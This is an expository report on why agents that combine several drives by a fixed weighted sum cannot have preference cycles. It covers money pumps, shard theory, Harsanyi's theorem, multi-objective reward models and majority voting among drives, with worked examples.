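# Why a weighted sum of several drives never produces preference cycles

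## Drives, preferences and cycles

A preference cycle is a set of preferences that runs in a circle, as when an agent prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Decision theorists have argued since the 1950s about whether a rational agent can have one. A separate question is what we can learn from a cycle about how the agent works. An agent whose preferences never cycle may still want several things, such as more money and more respect, because whether its preferences cycle depends on how it combines those wants into a single choice. Conflicting wants seem likely to produce cycles, so the absence of cycles can look like stronger evidence of a single want than it is.

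In this report, a *drive* is an internal criterion that scores options and influences the agent's choice. The definition doesn't depend on any theory of brains or feelings. A taste for sugar and a concern for fire safety can both be drives.

### Preferences and cycles

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as an agent's subjective comparative evaluation. A preference always relates two things, unlike "good" or "desired", which apply to one thing at a time. An agent that strictly prefers X to Y does not also strictly prefer Y to X. An agent is indifferent between X and Y when it counts them as equally good. Preferences are incomplete when an agent neither prefers one of two options nor is indifferent between them. For example, a person who must choose between the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda may be unable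 to rank the two, and may also deny that they are equally bad.

Preferences are transitive when preferring X to Y and Y to Z always implies preferring X to Z. A preference cycle is a chain of strict preferences that returns to its start. Every cycle breaks transitivity, but transitivity can also fail without a cycle. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z but is indifferent between X and Z. Its preferences are not transitive, yet no chain of strict preferences leads from Z back to X. The encyclopedia gives a well-known example with a thousand cups of coffee, each containing one more grain of sugar than the last. A drinker who dislikes sugar cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups, and so is indifferent between them, but prefers the first cup to the last. The drinker's indifference is not transitive, but there is no cycle because every link in a cycle must be a strict preference.

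*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) opens with an example of a real preference cycle. In 1955, a university dean has three contracts for a candidate: a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B), and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The candidate prefers A to B, because A brings more prestige for only slightly less money, and prefers B to C for the same reason. But C pays $1,000 more than A, which is enough to outweigh the prestige, so the candidate prefers C to A. None of these preferences is strange on its own, but together they leave the candidate without a best contract, because for each contract there is another that the candidate prefers.

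The dean can make money from this with a scheme called a money pump. Suppose the candidate holds contract A and will pay $20 for any swap to a preferred contract. The candidate pays to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A, and ends up with the original contract, $60 poorer and willing to make the same trades again. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes published this example in 1955, crediting Norman Dalkey, and the term "money pump" dates from 1965. The scheme works only if the agent will always give up some money for each improvement, no matter how much it has already paid. Gustafsson concedes that an agent that knows the whole series of offers in advance can foresee the result and refuse some of them, but responds with more elaborate pumps meant to exploit agents with foresight too.

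All of that concerns whether an agent *ought* to have cyclic preferences. To understand what sort of agent *would* have them, we have to look at where the candidate's cycle came from.

### Several drives, one choice

The candidate has two drives, pay and prestige, and ranks the contracts C, B, A by pay and A, B, C by prestige. Following either drive alone would give transitive preferences. The cycle arises from how the candidate combines them, going by prestige when the salaries are close and by pay when they are far apart.

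In an agent with several drives, each drive assigns every option a number, its *component utility*, which records how well the option does by that drive alone. These numbers alone don't determine a choice. In the encyclopedia's example, someone choosing a building design may care about cost, sustainability, looks and fire safety, and can know exactly how each design does on each count without knowing which one to build. When no two drives disagree about a pair of designs, there is little to settle. When they do disagree, the agent needs a *combining rule* to turn the component utilities into one verdict.

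An agent can resolve conflicts between its drives in many ways. It can put everything on a common scale and add, as cost-benefit analysis does with money. It can choose the option most of its drives favour, or treat every conflict as a tie. People often weigh the considerations by intuition, case by case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this is practical but offers no efficient way to keep decisions consistent. People also sometimes revise one of the conflicting preferences to reduce the conflict.

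The most important distinction among these rules is whether they give each option a *score*, a single number that does not depend on the other options. A fixed weighted sum does this by multiplying each component utility by a constant weight and adding the results, and the option with the higher score is chosen. A *pairwise rule* instead compares two options drive by drive, without scoring either one, and its result applies only to that pair. The candidate in the dean's office uses a pairwise rule, because what counts as a small gap in pay depends on which two contracts are being compared.

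An agent whose drives each rank the options consistently can still have incomplete or intransitive preferences overall, even if the rule for combining the drives seems sensible. The encyclopedia reports a 1986 result by Steedman and Krause about rules that use only the order in which each drive ranks the options and ignore how much better one option is than another. No such rule can satisfy four plausible-looking conditions and also guarantee complete and transitive preferences. The result does not apply to fixed weighted sums, which also use the size of the component utilities.

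Researchers do draw conclusions about an agent's internal structure from preference cycles. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) repeatedly asked seven language models, the systems behind chatbots, to choose between pairs of options. They found inconsistencies too large to be random noise around a single ranking, and proposed that each model's choices mix several rankings, each consistent in itself. They call this an *as if* description of behaviour and make no claim about mechanism. Even if the inference from cycles to several rankings is sound, the absence of cycles does not show that an agent has only one drive, because an agent that chooses by a weighted sum of several drives has no cycles either.

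### Shard theory

The backwards inference matters most for theories in which agents have many drives by nature. One such theory is shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022. It began as an account of how human values form, and its proponents also apply it to artificial agents. It starts from reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a reward strengthens the computations that led to it.

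*Shard Theory* (Udell, 2022) uses the example of a baby who at first moves more or less at random. Eventually a lollipop lands on the baby's tongue, and the sugar activates inborn reward circuitry. This circuitry is too crude to recognize a lollipop, so it strengthens whatever computations have just been running, including the one that responded to a bright red disk in the middle of the visual field. The next time a red disk appears, that computation is more likely to fire, and if it leads to sugar again, it grows stronger still. Such computations link up with others, as when crying for the lollipop becomes linked with reaching for it, and over time they form larger structures that respond to more situations. Random twitches that happened to precede a reward do not last in the same way, because they do not reliably lead to another one.

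The result is a *shard*, a learned influence on decisions that certain contexts activate. Pope and Turner write that a shard of value consists of "contextually activated computations which are downstream of similar historical reinforcement events". The summary in *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner was then a postdoctoral researcher, uses friendship as its example. A friend's smile triggers a reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to meet up or tell a joke. The person ends up with a "friendship-shard" that pushes toward spending time together whenever the friend is near.

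A grown agent has many shards, which can pull in different directions. Pope and Turner describe them as bidding for plans. When a baby's juice-shard is active, it makes the baby more likely to settle on a plan that ends in juice and less likely to settle on one that does not. "Bidding" is a metaphor that makes shards sound more deliberate than they are, since Pope and Turner think most are about as purposeful as a thermostat. Still, we can treat a shard as a drive if we read the strength of its bid for a plan as the component utility it gives that plan. The fit is loose, because a drive in the plain sense scores every option all the time, while a shard may be inactive in most situations. It is therefore an open question whether a shard has anything like a fixed weight.

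If shard theory is right, it seems natural to expect preference cycles. Lawrence Chan, who wrote a critical summary of the theory in December 2022, gave the example of a baby that flip-flops between an interesting adult and a bottle of juice. An agent with one fixed ranking of outcomes would have no obvious reason to do that.

Chan's summary also explains why nobody can answer yes or no straight away. Shard theorists had described the drives, but as far as Chan could tell, they had made no specific claims about the rule for combining them, including what form the bids take, how the planner works, how much weight each shard has, or how the bids add up to an action.

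Udell's overview shows how wide that gap is, because it describes two ways shards might combine. In the first, each shard represents a term in the agent's utility function, the function that ranks possible worlds for it, which suggests a sum. In the second, the larger and cleverer shards negotiate. Udell imagines a person who turns down the best law school on offer because it would feed an egoistic streak. He explains that the person's other shards steer away from the school while they still have a veto, which does not work like a term in a sum. Udell reconciles the two accounts by suggesting that perfect negotiation would come to resemble the pursuit of one blended utility function, while poor negotiation would produce flip-flopping and relapses. That may be so, but it does not specify how an actual agent, whose negotiation is imperfect, would behave. The theory has not obviously advanced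 since. In *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, a later forum discussion that starts from Chan's summary, participants called the theory useful for describing current systems but seriously incomplete, and none of them supplied the missing rule for how shards combine.

### What would an absence of cycles show?

None of this would matter much if we could look inside an agent and count its shards, but nobody can yet. Chan noted in 2022 that shard theory had neither a precise definition of a shard nor a procedure for finding one. *LLMs linearly represent the accuracy of their next-token predictions*, a more recent set of research notes, suggests that someone try making the definition measurable by grouping the changes that reinforcement learning makes to a network's parameters and treating each group's typical direction of change as a shard. Meanwhile,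 we can test for preference cycles using behaviour alone, by offering the agent pairs of options and checking whether its choices form a loop.

Suppose an agent of the kind Pope and Turner describe takes such a test and shows no cycles. Is that evidence against its having several drives?

From the outside, the agent looks simple. When preferences over a finite set of options are complete and transitive, a single list of numbers can always reproduce them, with higher numbers for preferred options. The list describes the agent's choices but is no evidence of how many drives produced them. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Do large language models rank moral values?* They tested whether language models' moral choices are transitive, because a model cannot be ranking moral wrongs if its choices fit no ranking. But they deny that fitting a ranking shows that a model is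 ranking moral wrongs, since a process with no moral content may have produced the same choices.

An observation counts against a hypothesis only if the hypothesis made that observation less likely than its rivals did. The hypothesis that an agent has several drives does not make preference cycles likely or unlikely unless it also specifies how the agent combines those drives. The dean's three contracts illustrate this. Suppose the candidate has the same two drives as before but adds them up, with each step in academic rank worth a fixed sum of money.

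| Contract | Salary | Score if each rank is worth $400 | Score if each rank is worth $600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: full professor | $5,000 | $5,800 | $6,200 |
| B: associate professor | $5,500 | $5,900 | $6,100 |
| C: assistant professor | $6,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 |

If the candidate values each rank of prestige at $400, they prefer C to B and B to A. At $600 the order reverses, and at $500 all three contracts tie. No value per rank produces a cycle, so the dean can't sell the candidate the same contract twice. Yet the candidate still cares about both pay and prestige. If the candidate adds the two drives together, the absence of a cycle doesn't show whether one drive was at work or two. But if the candidate decides by prestige when the gap in pay is small and by pay when it is large, these same contracts do produce a cycle, and its absence would be surprising.

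## An agent that adds its drives with fixed weights

A household robot has three drives: clean floors, quiet and a full battery. It has a free hour and can vacuum the whole flat on low power (X), dust the shelves (Y), or vacuum the kitchen at full power for ten minutes (Z). Each drive gives each option a component utility.

| Option | Clean floors | Quiet | Battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: vacuum the flat slowly | 3 | 1 | 0 |
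| Y: dust the shelves | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Z: vacuum the kitchen fast | 2 | 0 | 4 |

The scores are X = (3,1,0), Y = (0,3,2) and Z = (2,0,4). Each option scores highest on a different drive, so no option is best for all three. If the robot weights the drives equally, the totals for X, Y and Z are 4, 5 and 6, and it prefers Z to Y to X. If clean floors count four times as much as each of the other drives, the totals are 13, 5 and 12, and it prefers X to Z to Y.

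Three options can stand in six different orders, leaving ties aside, and some set of weights produces each of them.

| Weights (floors, quiet, battery) | X | Y | Z | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Z, Y, X |
| 4, 1, 1 | 13 | 5 | 12 | X, Z, Y |
| 2, 1, 1 | 7 | 5 | 8 | Z, X, Y |
| 1, 2, 1 | 5 | 8 | 6 | Y, Z, X |
| 2, 3, 1 | 9 | 11 | 8 | Y, X, Z |
| 3, 3, 1 | 12 | 11 | 10 | X, Y, Z |

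The robot's choices over the three pairs could also form a cycle, either X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, or the reverse, but no weights produce either cycle.

### Why the loop cannot close

Call the weights *a* for clean floors, *b* for quiet and *c* for battery, and write S(X) for the total score of X. The differences in score around the loop are:

- S(X) − S(Y) = 3*a* − 2*b* − 2*c*
- S(Y) − S(Z) = −2*a* + 3*b* − 2*c*
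- S(Z) − S(X) = −*a* − *b* + 4*c*

For the robot to prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, all three differences must be positive. But each column adds up to zero (3 − 2 − 1 for *a*, −2 + 3 − 1 for *b*, and −2 − 2 + 4 for *c*), so the three differences add up to zero whatever the weights are, and they cannot all be positive. The reverse cycle is impossible too, because it would require all three to be negative.

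The same argument covers any number of drives and any length of loop. With *n* drives, the score of an option A is S(A) = w₁u₁(A) + w₂u₂(A) + … + wₙuₙ(A), where each *u* is a component utility and each *w* a constant weight. Suppose an agent with such a score had a cycle running from A₁ to A₂ and so on to Aₖ, then back to A₁. Add up the differences along the way:

[S(A₁) − S(A₂)] + [S(A₂) − S(A₃)] + … + [S(Aₖ) − S(A₁)] = 0

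Every score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the brackets sum to zero. In a cycle every bracket would have to be positive, which would make the sum positive too, so the agent cannot have a cycle. The argument holds for any number of drives *n*, so a robot with ten thousand drives cannot cycle any more than a robot with one can.

Allowing ties does not make a preference cycle possible. If some links in the loop are ties but at least one is a strict preference, no difference is negative and at least one is positive, so the sum still cannot be zero. Indifference is therefore also transitive for such an agent. A coffee drinker who cannot taste one extra grain of sugar, and so is indifferent to it, but who cares about a thousand, is not choosing by a fixed weighted sum.

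Negative weights don't produce cycles either, because the proof doesn't depend on the sign of any weight. A robot with weights 1, 1 and −1 works against its own battery drive, but its totals of 4, 1 and −2 still put the options in order.

The result also holds for lotteries (options whose outcome depends on chance) if the agent scores each one by the average total of its outcomes, weighted by probability. Each lottery then has a single score, like any other option. A coin flip between X and Z, for example, has component utilities of 2.5, 0.5 and 2, so with equal weights it scores 5, the same as Y.

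### What the proof assumes

The weights have to stay constant across comparisons. Suppose the robot used the weights (4,1,1) to compare X with Y, (1,2,1) to compare Y with Z, and equal weights to compare Z with X. It would prefer X to Y by 13 to 5, Y to Z by 8 to 6, and Z to X by 6 to 4, which is a cycle.

Weights can also shift without anyone deciding to change them. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) describes an agent with one drive for work and one for play. A day of play is worth 0.5 and a day of work 0.3, but each day of delay halves the value of play and reduces the value of work by only a tenth. The agent adds the two values, and its best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on, which scores 3.20. Playing for two days and then working scores 3.18, working from the start scores 3.00, and playing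 forever scores 1.00.

Today, the agent calculates that playing tomorrow instead of working would gain 0.25 and lose 0.27, so it plans to work. When it repeats the sum tomorrow, with no delay left, the same swap gains 0.50 and loses 0.30, so it plays. This happens every day, and the agent ends up with the plan it ranked last. Its preferences contain no cycle on any single day. But the passing of time changes how much play counts relative to work, so pooling its answers from different days would mix several preference orders together.

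The utility each drive assigns to an option must not depend on the alternatives. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, repeat an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a dinner guest politely leaves the last apple in the bowl but would take the same apple if there were two. A drive for politeness gives "take this apple" a different number in the two situations. One could fix this by counting "the last apple" and "one of two apples" as different options, but then the same option never appears in both comparisons. If every comparison is treated this way, transitivity can no longer be tested.

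Muñoz (2022), in *Sources of transitivity*, separates two requirements for transitivity. A thing's value must stay the same whatever we compare it with, and it must be possible to rank values like numbers on a line. Neither is enough alone. Adding guarantees the one-dimensional ranking because it combines any number of dimensions into a single number. The value doesn't have to be intrinsic. A baseball team's number of wins depends on the other teams, but the same number goes into every comparison, so a ranking by wins is transitive even if team A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A.

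The drives also need a fixed common scale. Multiplying all of one drive's component utilities by four affects the total exactly as multiplying its weight by four would, so changing a drive's units changes its weight. This can happen under a rule that looks fair. One of the rules Peitler and Schlag derive for combining several people's preferences sets each person's worst option on the current menu to 0 and the best to 1, then adds with equal weights.

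With all three options available, this rule gives the robot's option X a total of about 1.33, Y 1.5 and Z about 1.67, so Z ranks first. If Y is removed, each drive gives 1 to whichever remaining option it favours and 0 to the other. X gets 2 points, from clean floors and quiet, and Z gets 1, so X beats Z. The same calculation for the other pairs shows that Z beats Y and Y beats X. These preferences form a cycle, even though the robot adds its drives with equal nominal weights. When there are only two options, the rescaling keeps only which one each drive favours, so adding the scores amounts to a majority vote among the drives.

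Peitler and Schlag deliberately let the scale depend on the menu because they think that what is feasible can be relevant to what is fair. They also derive a version in which the scale covers every option possible in the setting, including those not on the current menu. This scale stays the same across menus, so the proof that rules out loops applies again.

### Adding is not what matters

The loop proof requires only that each option has one score, however the agent arrived at it. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, the psychologist Amos Tversky (1969) shows that a model which adds up an option's good points is transitive, and then remarks that the argument "does not depend on the additivity assumption". The proof therefore applies to any rule that gives each option a number and prefers the higher number.

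The robot would also avoid cycles if it multiplied its component utilities, or if it ranked options by their lowest or highest component utility. Multiplying and going by the lowest both give a three-way tie here, because every option has a zero somewhere. Adding one to every component utility removes the zeros and makes the products 8 for X, 12 for Y and 15 for Z, so Z ranks first and X last. Going by the highest component utility, on the original numbers, puts Z first and leaves X and Y tied. A robot that goes by the lowest never lets a strong drive make up for a neglected one, while a robot that goes by the highest mostly ignores neglect.

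A robot that multiplies 4, 2 and 1 makes the same choices between sure outcomes as a robot that adds their logarithms. This is because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and taking logarithms of positive numbers keeps them in the same order. If we can observe only those choices, we can't tell whether the robot adds or multiplies.

### The single-drive twin

We cannot tell from the choices of an agent with fixed weights how it combines its drives, or even how many drives it has. A second robot with only one drive, whose component utilities are 4 for X, 5 for Y and 6 for Z, makes the same choice as the equally weighted robot from every pair, every larger menu and any set of lotteries over the three. Similarly, any agent with a fixed weighted sum S makes the same choices as an agent whose only drive assigns each option its value of S.

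A single drive could produce these same numbers without adding up three others. Suppose the second robot wants only its owner's approval, and the owner happens to approve of each option to exactly the degree that it scores on floors, quiet and battery together. This robot doesn't care about its battery for its own sake. It differs from the first robot internally and would behave differently if the owner's tastes changed, but as long as they stay the same, the two robots behave identically.

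We can also split one total into as many drives as we like. The totals 4, 5 and 6 are the sum of the original three drives, but they are also the sum of a drive with component utilities 10, 0 and 3 and another with −6, 5 and 3. Any numbers will do for the first drive, as long as the second makes up the difference. Even a perfect record of the robot's choices is compatible with one drive, two drives or a thousand, so we can't tell from its choices alone how many drives it has.

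Even someone who knew the number of drives couldn't work out their weights from the record of choices. A drive with weight 4 and component utilities 3, 0 and 2 contributes exactly as much as a drive with weight 1 and component utilities 12, 0 and 8.

The twin's drive cannot always be a *Markovian reward*, the usual form in reinforcement learning, which is given at each step and depends only on the present situation and action. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) considers agents that pursue several such rewards at once, for example by maximizing whichever total is lowest or by putting the rewards in strict order of priority. No single Markovian reward reproduces these agents' aims, except in degenerate cases, such as when one reward is always the lowest. Their preferences over whole courses of action still contain no cycles, but their twins need a drive that scores each course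 of action as a whole.

If an agent adds rewards that all discount the future at the same rate, their weighted sum is itself a Markovian reward, and the twin can run on that. Pitis proves that when the rates differ, as with work and play, no Markovian reward can combine the drives and keep the agent's plans consistent over time. An observer might therefore be able to show from an agent's behaviour that it had more than one reward, but only if the observer already knew that it ran on Markovian rewards.

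### Harsanyi's theorem

An agent that ranks options by a fixed weighted sum never has cyclic preferences, but an agent can avoid cycles without using one. The robot that ranks each option by its lowest component utility is an example. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved which additional conditions imply a weighted sum. His theorem was about adding up the well-being of different people, but Pitis also applies it to a single individual's competing interests, such as an agent's drives.

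The result depends on three assumptions. Each drive taken alone ranks lotteries as expected utility theory requires, the agent as a whole does too, and the agent is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every drive is (*Pareto indifference*). Expected utility theory requires the ranking to be complete and transitive. It also requires that mixing the same chance of a third lottery into both options does not reverse the preference between them, and that no lottery is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else.

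Under these assumptions, the agent's utility for any lottery equals a constant plus a weighted sum of the drives' utilities. Pitis points out that the weights are the same in every situation and for every course of action.

The reason is less mysterious than it sounds, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain it with two people and some fruit. Their argument carries over to two of the robot's drives, clean floors and quiet, each measured from 0 to 1. Write V(1,0) for the robot's utility when floors are perfect and quiet is at its worst, and set V(0,0) to zero. Now compare two coin flips:

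- Heads gives (1,1) and tails gives (0,0).
- Heads gives (1,0) and tails gives (0,1).

Both coins give the clean-floors drive and the quiet drive an even chance of 1 or 0. Each drive is therefore indifferent between the coins, so the robot must be too. Its average utility is half of V(1,1) for the coin at the top and half of V(1,0) plus half of V(0,1) for the other. These averages must be equal, so V(1,1) = V(1,0) + V(0,1), which means the robot adds its drives.

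Partial satisfaction works the same way. On the clean-floors drive's scale, floors at level 0.6 are worth the same as a 60% chance of perfect floors, so when quiet is at zero, the robot must value them at 0.6 times V(1,0). The weight on clean floors is V(1,0), and the weight on quiet is V(0,1).

A robot that multiplies its component utilities fails this test. It values the coin that pays (1,1) or (0,0) at 0.5 and the other coin at 0, although each drive gives both coins the same expected utility. Choices between lotteries can therefore reveal a difference that choices between sure outcomes would not, provided we know what the drives are.

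That robot isn't obviously making a mistake. Someone who wants both good food and good company at dinner may reasonably prefer a chance of getting both to the certainty of getting only one. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that critics have accepted the Pareto assumption when outcomes are certain but attacked it in risky cases, and that others reject the axiom about mixing in a third prospect. Those disputes are about how one ought to judge, but to predict what an agent will do, we only need to know whether it meets the assumptions.

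Peitler and Schlag observe that Harsanyi did not identify the weights in his theorem. Some may be negative, because Pareto indifference only requires the agent to be indifferent when all its drives are. Pitis deliberately keeps the assumption this weak so that, if everyone except a sociopath is indifferent, the group may prefer the opposite of what the sociopath wants. A standard complaint against the theorem is that the weights cannot be separated from the utilities within expected utility theory. Mononen shows in *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that they can often be separated outside that framework.

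Harsanyi's formula also tacitly assumes that everyone involved assigns the same probabilities. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) analyzes an agent that serves two principals who disagree about the world. To serve them efficiently, the agent has to multiply each principal's weight by the probability that principal's beliefs gave to what the agent has since observed, so the principal who predicted better gains influence. If the principals share the same beliefs, their relative weights stay fixed and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's formula. Drives with their own forecasts would raise the same problem.

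Like the twin argument, Harsanyi's theorem cannot show how many drives an agent has. It takes a list of drives as given and establishes how a certain kind of agent must combine them. For the single-drive twin, the result is a sum with one term.

### Reward models that add

We know how many objectives some AI systems have because their designers listed them. Developers often train chatbots with a *reward model*, a second system that scores each response, and adjust the chatbot so that its responses score higher. Some reward models grade several qualities separately and combine the grades. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) mentions ArmoRM, a multi-dimensional reward model from 2024, and points out that such systems still decide by a single score or a linear combination of scores, so their preferences remain transitive.

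This system works like the household robot, but it adds grades for qualities such as helpfulness and safety instead of scores for floors and batteries. The weights may vary from prompt to prompt, but all responses to one prompt share the same weights, so the reward cannot rank them in a cycle. Anyone who inferred from the absence of cycles that such a system has a single objective would be wrong, as its documentation would show.

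Most reward models learn from people's choices between two responses, using a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two responses, the formula gives the probability that a person chooses A as 1/(1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))). With the robot's totals of 4, 5 and 6 as the rewards for X, Y and Z, Z beats Y 73% of the time, Y beats X 73% of the time, and Z beats X 88% of the time. Individual choices vary, but the option with the higher reward always wins more often than it loses, so the relation "wins more often" cannot form a cycle.

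Because the logarithm of the odds that A beats B equals r(A) − r(B), the formula also implies the stronger condition that the log odds around any loop add up to zero, as the score differences did. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves the converse: if the log odds add up to zero around every loop, some set of rewards fits the probabilities perfectly, and it is unique except for a constant added to all of them.

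Data can fail this test without containing any cycle. In an example of Xing's, with one choice of scale, A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time, and B beats C 88% of the time, so the order is A, B, C. The log odds are 0.4, 0.4 and 2.0. Going around the loop from A to B to C and back to A, they sum to 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0 instead of zero. No rewards fit these odds exactly, and the closest fit ranks B above A because B's large margin over C raises its fitted reward.

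Xing explains such data using only one underlying scale of quality. People notice some differences more easily than others, and here the gap between B and C is especially easy to notice. In votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of two chatbots, Xing found a cyclic component too large to be sampling noise. Uneven attention can produce such a component, so finding one is weak evidence that voters judge by several criteria.

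A looser requirement is that the majority's favourite in each pair gets the higher reward, whatever the percentages. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) shows that such rewards exist if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. It also shows that when at least three people rank the responses at random under a standard statistical model, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 very quickly as the number of responses grows. Real rankings are less random than that, but the result has encouraged interest in models that can represent a cycle.

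One of these is the General Preference Model, which scores pairs of responses instead of individual responses. In its simplest form, it places every response on a circle, and the score of A against B is the sine of the angle by which A is ahead of B. If three responses sit at 12, 4 and 8 on a clock face, the one at 4 is a third of a turn ahead of the one at 12, the one at 8 is equally far ahead of the one at 4, and the one at 12 is equally far ahead of the one at 8. Each scores 0.87 against the one it is ahead of, which the Bradley–Terry curve converts to a 70% chance of winning.

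The full model uses several such planes and adds their pair scores, with weights that depend on the prompt. For any one prompt the weights are constant, but the model's preferences can still cycle because each score belongs to a pair of options rather than to a single option. Even one plane on its own can produce a cycle.

Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, used a version with three planes to train a chatbot. The planes came to specialize in roughly recognizable trade-offs, such as helpfulness against verbosity and factual accuracy against fluency. The chatbot wrote eight responses to each prompt, and within each plane the training method averaged each response's pair scores against the other seven. It then rescaled the averages so that no plane could dominate and added them up across the planes.

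This last part again gives each response a single number. If the group contained only the three responses on the clock face, each would have one win and one equal loss, so all three would average zero. They would be tied in the training signal, even though the preference model represents the cycle.

On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which another AI model judges the responses, the trained chatbot won 56.5% of comparisons after a correction for length. A similar method with a Bradley–Terry reward reached 41.9%. Representing cycles probably does not explain the gap, because when Umer and colleagues used the same kind of preference model in two older training methods, both did slightly worse on this measure than with a Bradley–Terry reward. The separate treatment of each plane seems a more likely cause.

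Huang and colleagues found that the General Preference Model can't always represent a response that beats every member of a cycle. On the clock face, a fourth response could beat the other three only if it were less than half a turn ahead of each, and no point on the circle is. Adding planes helps, but for any fixed number of planes, some cycle leaves no room for such a response.

Their own model therefore adds a cyclic term to an ordinary reward. The score of A against B is r(A) − r(B) plus a cyclic score for the pair, and a response that beats all others gets a large *r*. They build on an earlier theorem that any pairwise preference score splits in exactly one way into a reward part and a purely cyclic part. On RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, they report small but consistent improvements over both the Bradley–Terry model and the General Preference Model, such as 1.23% with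 a two-billion-parameter base model.

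## Majority rule among drives

Suppose the household robot keeps its three drives and their component utilities but stops adding the utilities together. Instead, each drive votes for the option it scores higher in a pair, and the robot prefers the option with more votes.

| Pair | Clean floors | Quiet | Battery | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X against Y | X (3 to 0) | Y (3 to 1) | Y (2 to 0) | Y |
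| Y against Z | Z (2 to 0) | Y (3 to 0) | Z (4 to 2) | Z |
| Z against X | X (3 to 2) | X (1 to 0) | Z (4 to 0) | X |

Y beats X, Z beats Y and X beats Z, each by two votes to one. The robot produced the same cycle earlier by rescaling its drives for each pair, but here the component utilities stay the same in every comparison.

A robot like this has no best option. If it compares two options and then compares the winner with the third, the third always wins. For example, it picks Y over X and then drops Y for Z, but if it starts with Y and Z, it picks Z and then drops it for X.

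### Why the loop proof fails

The differences that cancelled out in the loop proof still cancel here, drive by drive, but the robot no longer uses them.

| Step | Clean floors | Quiet | Battery | Votes for and against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X to Y | −3 | +2 | +2 | 2 to 1 |
| Y to Z | +2 | −3 | +2 | 2 to 1 |
| Z to X | +1 | +1 | −4 | 2 to 1 |
| Total | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 to 3 |

Over the whole loop, the clean-floors drive gains 3 in two small steps and loses 3 in one large step. A vote records only the sign of each difference, so this drive casts two votes in favour and one against. The other two drives do the same, and every step around the loop wins a majority.

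An agent needs at least three drives to cycle this way. With two, one option beats another only if it scores higher on one drive and no lower on the other. Neither drive's score could therefore fall at any step of a cycle. Since each score must return to its starting value, neither could rise either, so no option would beat the next. The candidate in the dean's office cycled with only two drives because of a threshold, not a vote.

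Giving some drives more votes than others does little to prevent cycles. Suppose clean floors has 0.4 of the vote, quiet 0.35 and battery 0.25. Y beats X by 0.6 to 0.4, Z beats Y by 0.65 to 0.35, and X beats Z by 0.75 to 0.25, which is the same cycle as before. Any two of these drives outvote the third, so the weights make no difference. With three drives, they matter only if one drive holds at least half the vote, and then the agent never goes against that drive's preference.

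If the robot multiplies its component utilities by the same three weights and adds the results, X and Y score 1.55 each and Z scores 1.8, so there is no cycle. To tell whether an agent that gives its drives fixed weights can have cyclic preferences, we need to know whether it weights the drives' utilities or their votes.

### Kenneth May's marriage partners

The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem for an electorate in 1785. Three voters who each rank three candidates consistently can produce a majority for the first candidate over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first. Kenneth May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, applied the idea to a single person choosing by several criteria. He argued that utility theory could not describe many people's preferences even approximately, because a utility function requires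 transitive preferences.

Moscati (2004), in *Early Experiments in Consumer Demand Theory*, describes the experiment May ran to support this. May asked 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners, whom we can call P, Q and R. The three differed in intelligence, beauty and wealth:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | P | Q | R |
| Beauty | Q | R | P |
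| Wealth | R | P | Q |

The students compared the three partners two at a time, on different occasions, and could not declare a tie. Seventeen students, or 27%, chose P over Q, Q over R, and R over P. In each of these choices the chosen partner is better on two of the three criteria, and May concluded that these students had chosen whichever partner was better on most criteria.

Chance alone could produce about as many cycles as May found, since three coin flips produce a cycle a quarter of the time, which would be 15 or 16 students out of 62. But all 17 cycles ran in the direction May predicted, which favours his explanation, because coin flips would have sent about half of them the other way. However, May had built the partners so that anyone who gave the three criteria one vote each would cycle every time, so the other 45 students must have been doing something else.

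Tversky later listed May's experiment among several that had found no significant violation of weak stochastic transitivity. Under this condition, someone who chooses X over Y at least half the time, and Y over Z at least half the time, also chooses X over Z at least half the time. The condition concerns how often one person makes each choice, and Moscati mentions no repeated choices in May's design. A student torn between two partners could have completed a cycle by picking one on a whim. Moscati also notes that some later writers blamed the cycles on the ban on ties.

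In another experiment Moscati describes, the sociologist Arnold Rose asked 74 students to judge which crime was more serious in every pair from a list of 13. Rose counted 341 cycles. When the same students repeated the task two months later, he counted 336, but more than 90% of the original cycles did not recur. Those that did involved crimes the students had rated as almost equally serious. Rose attributed nearly all the cycles to carelessness and guessing.

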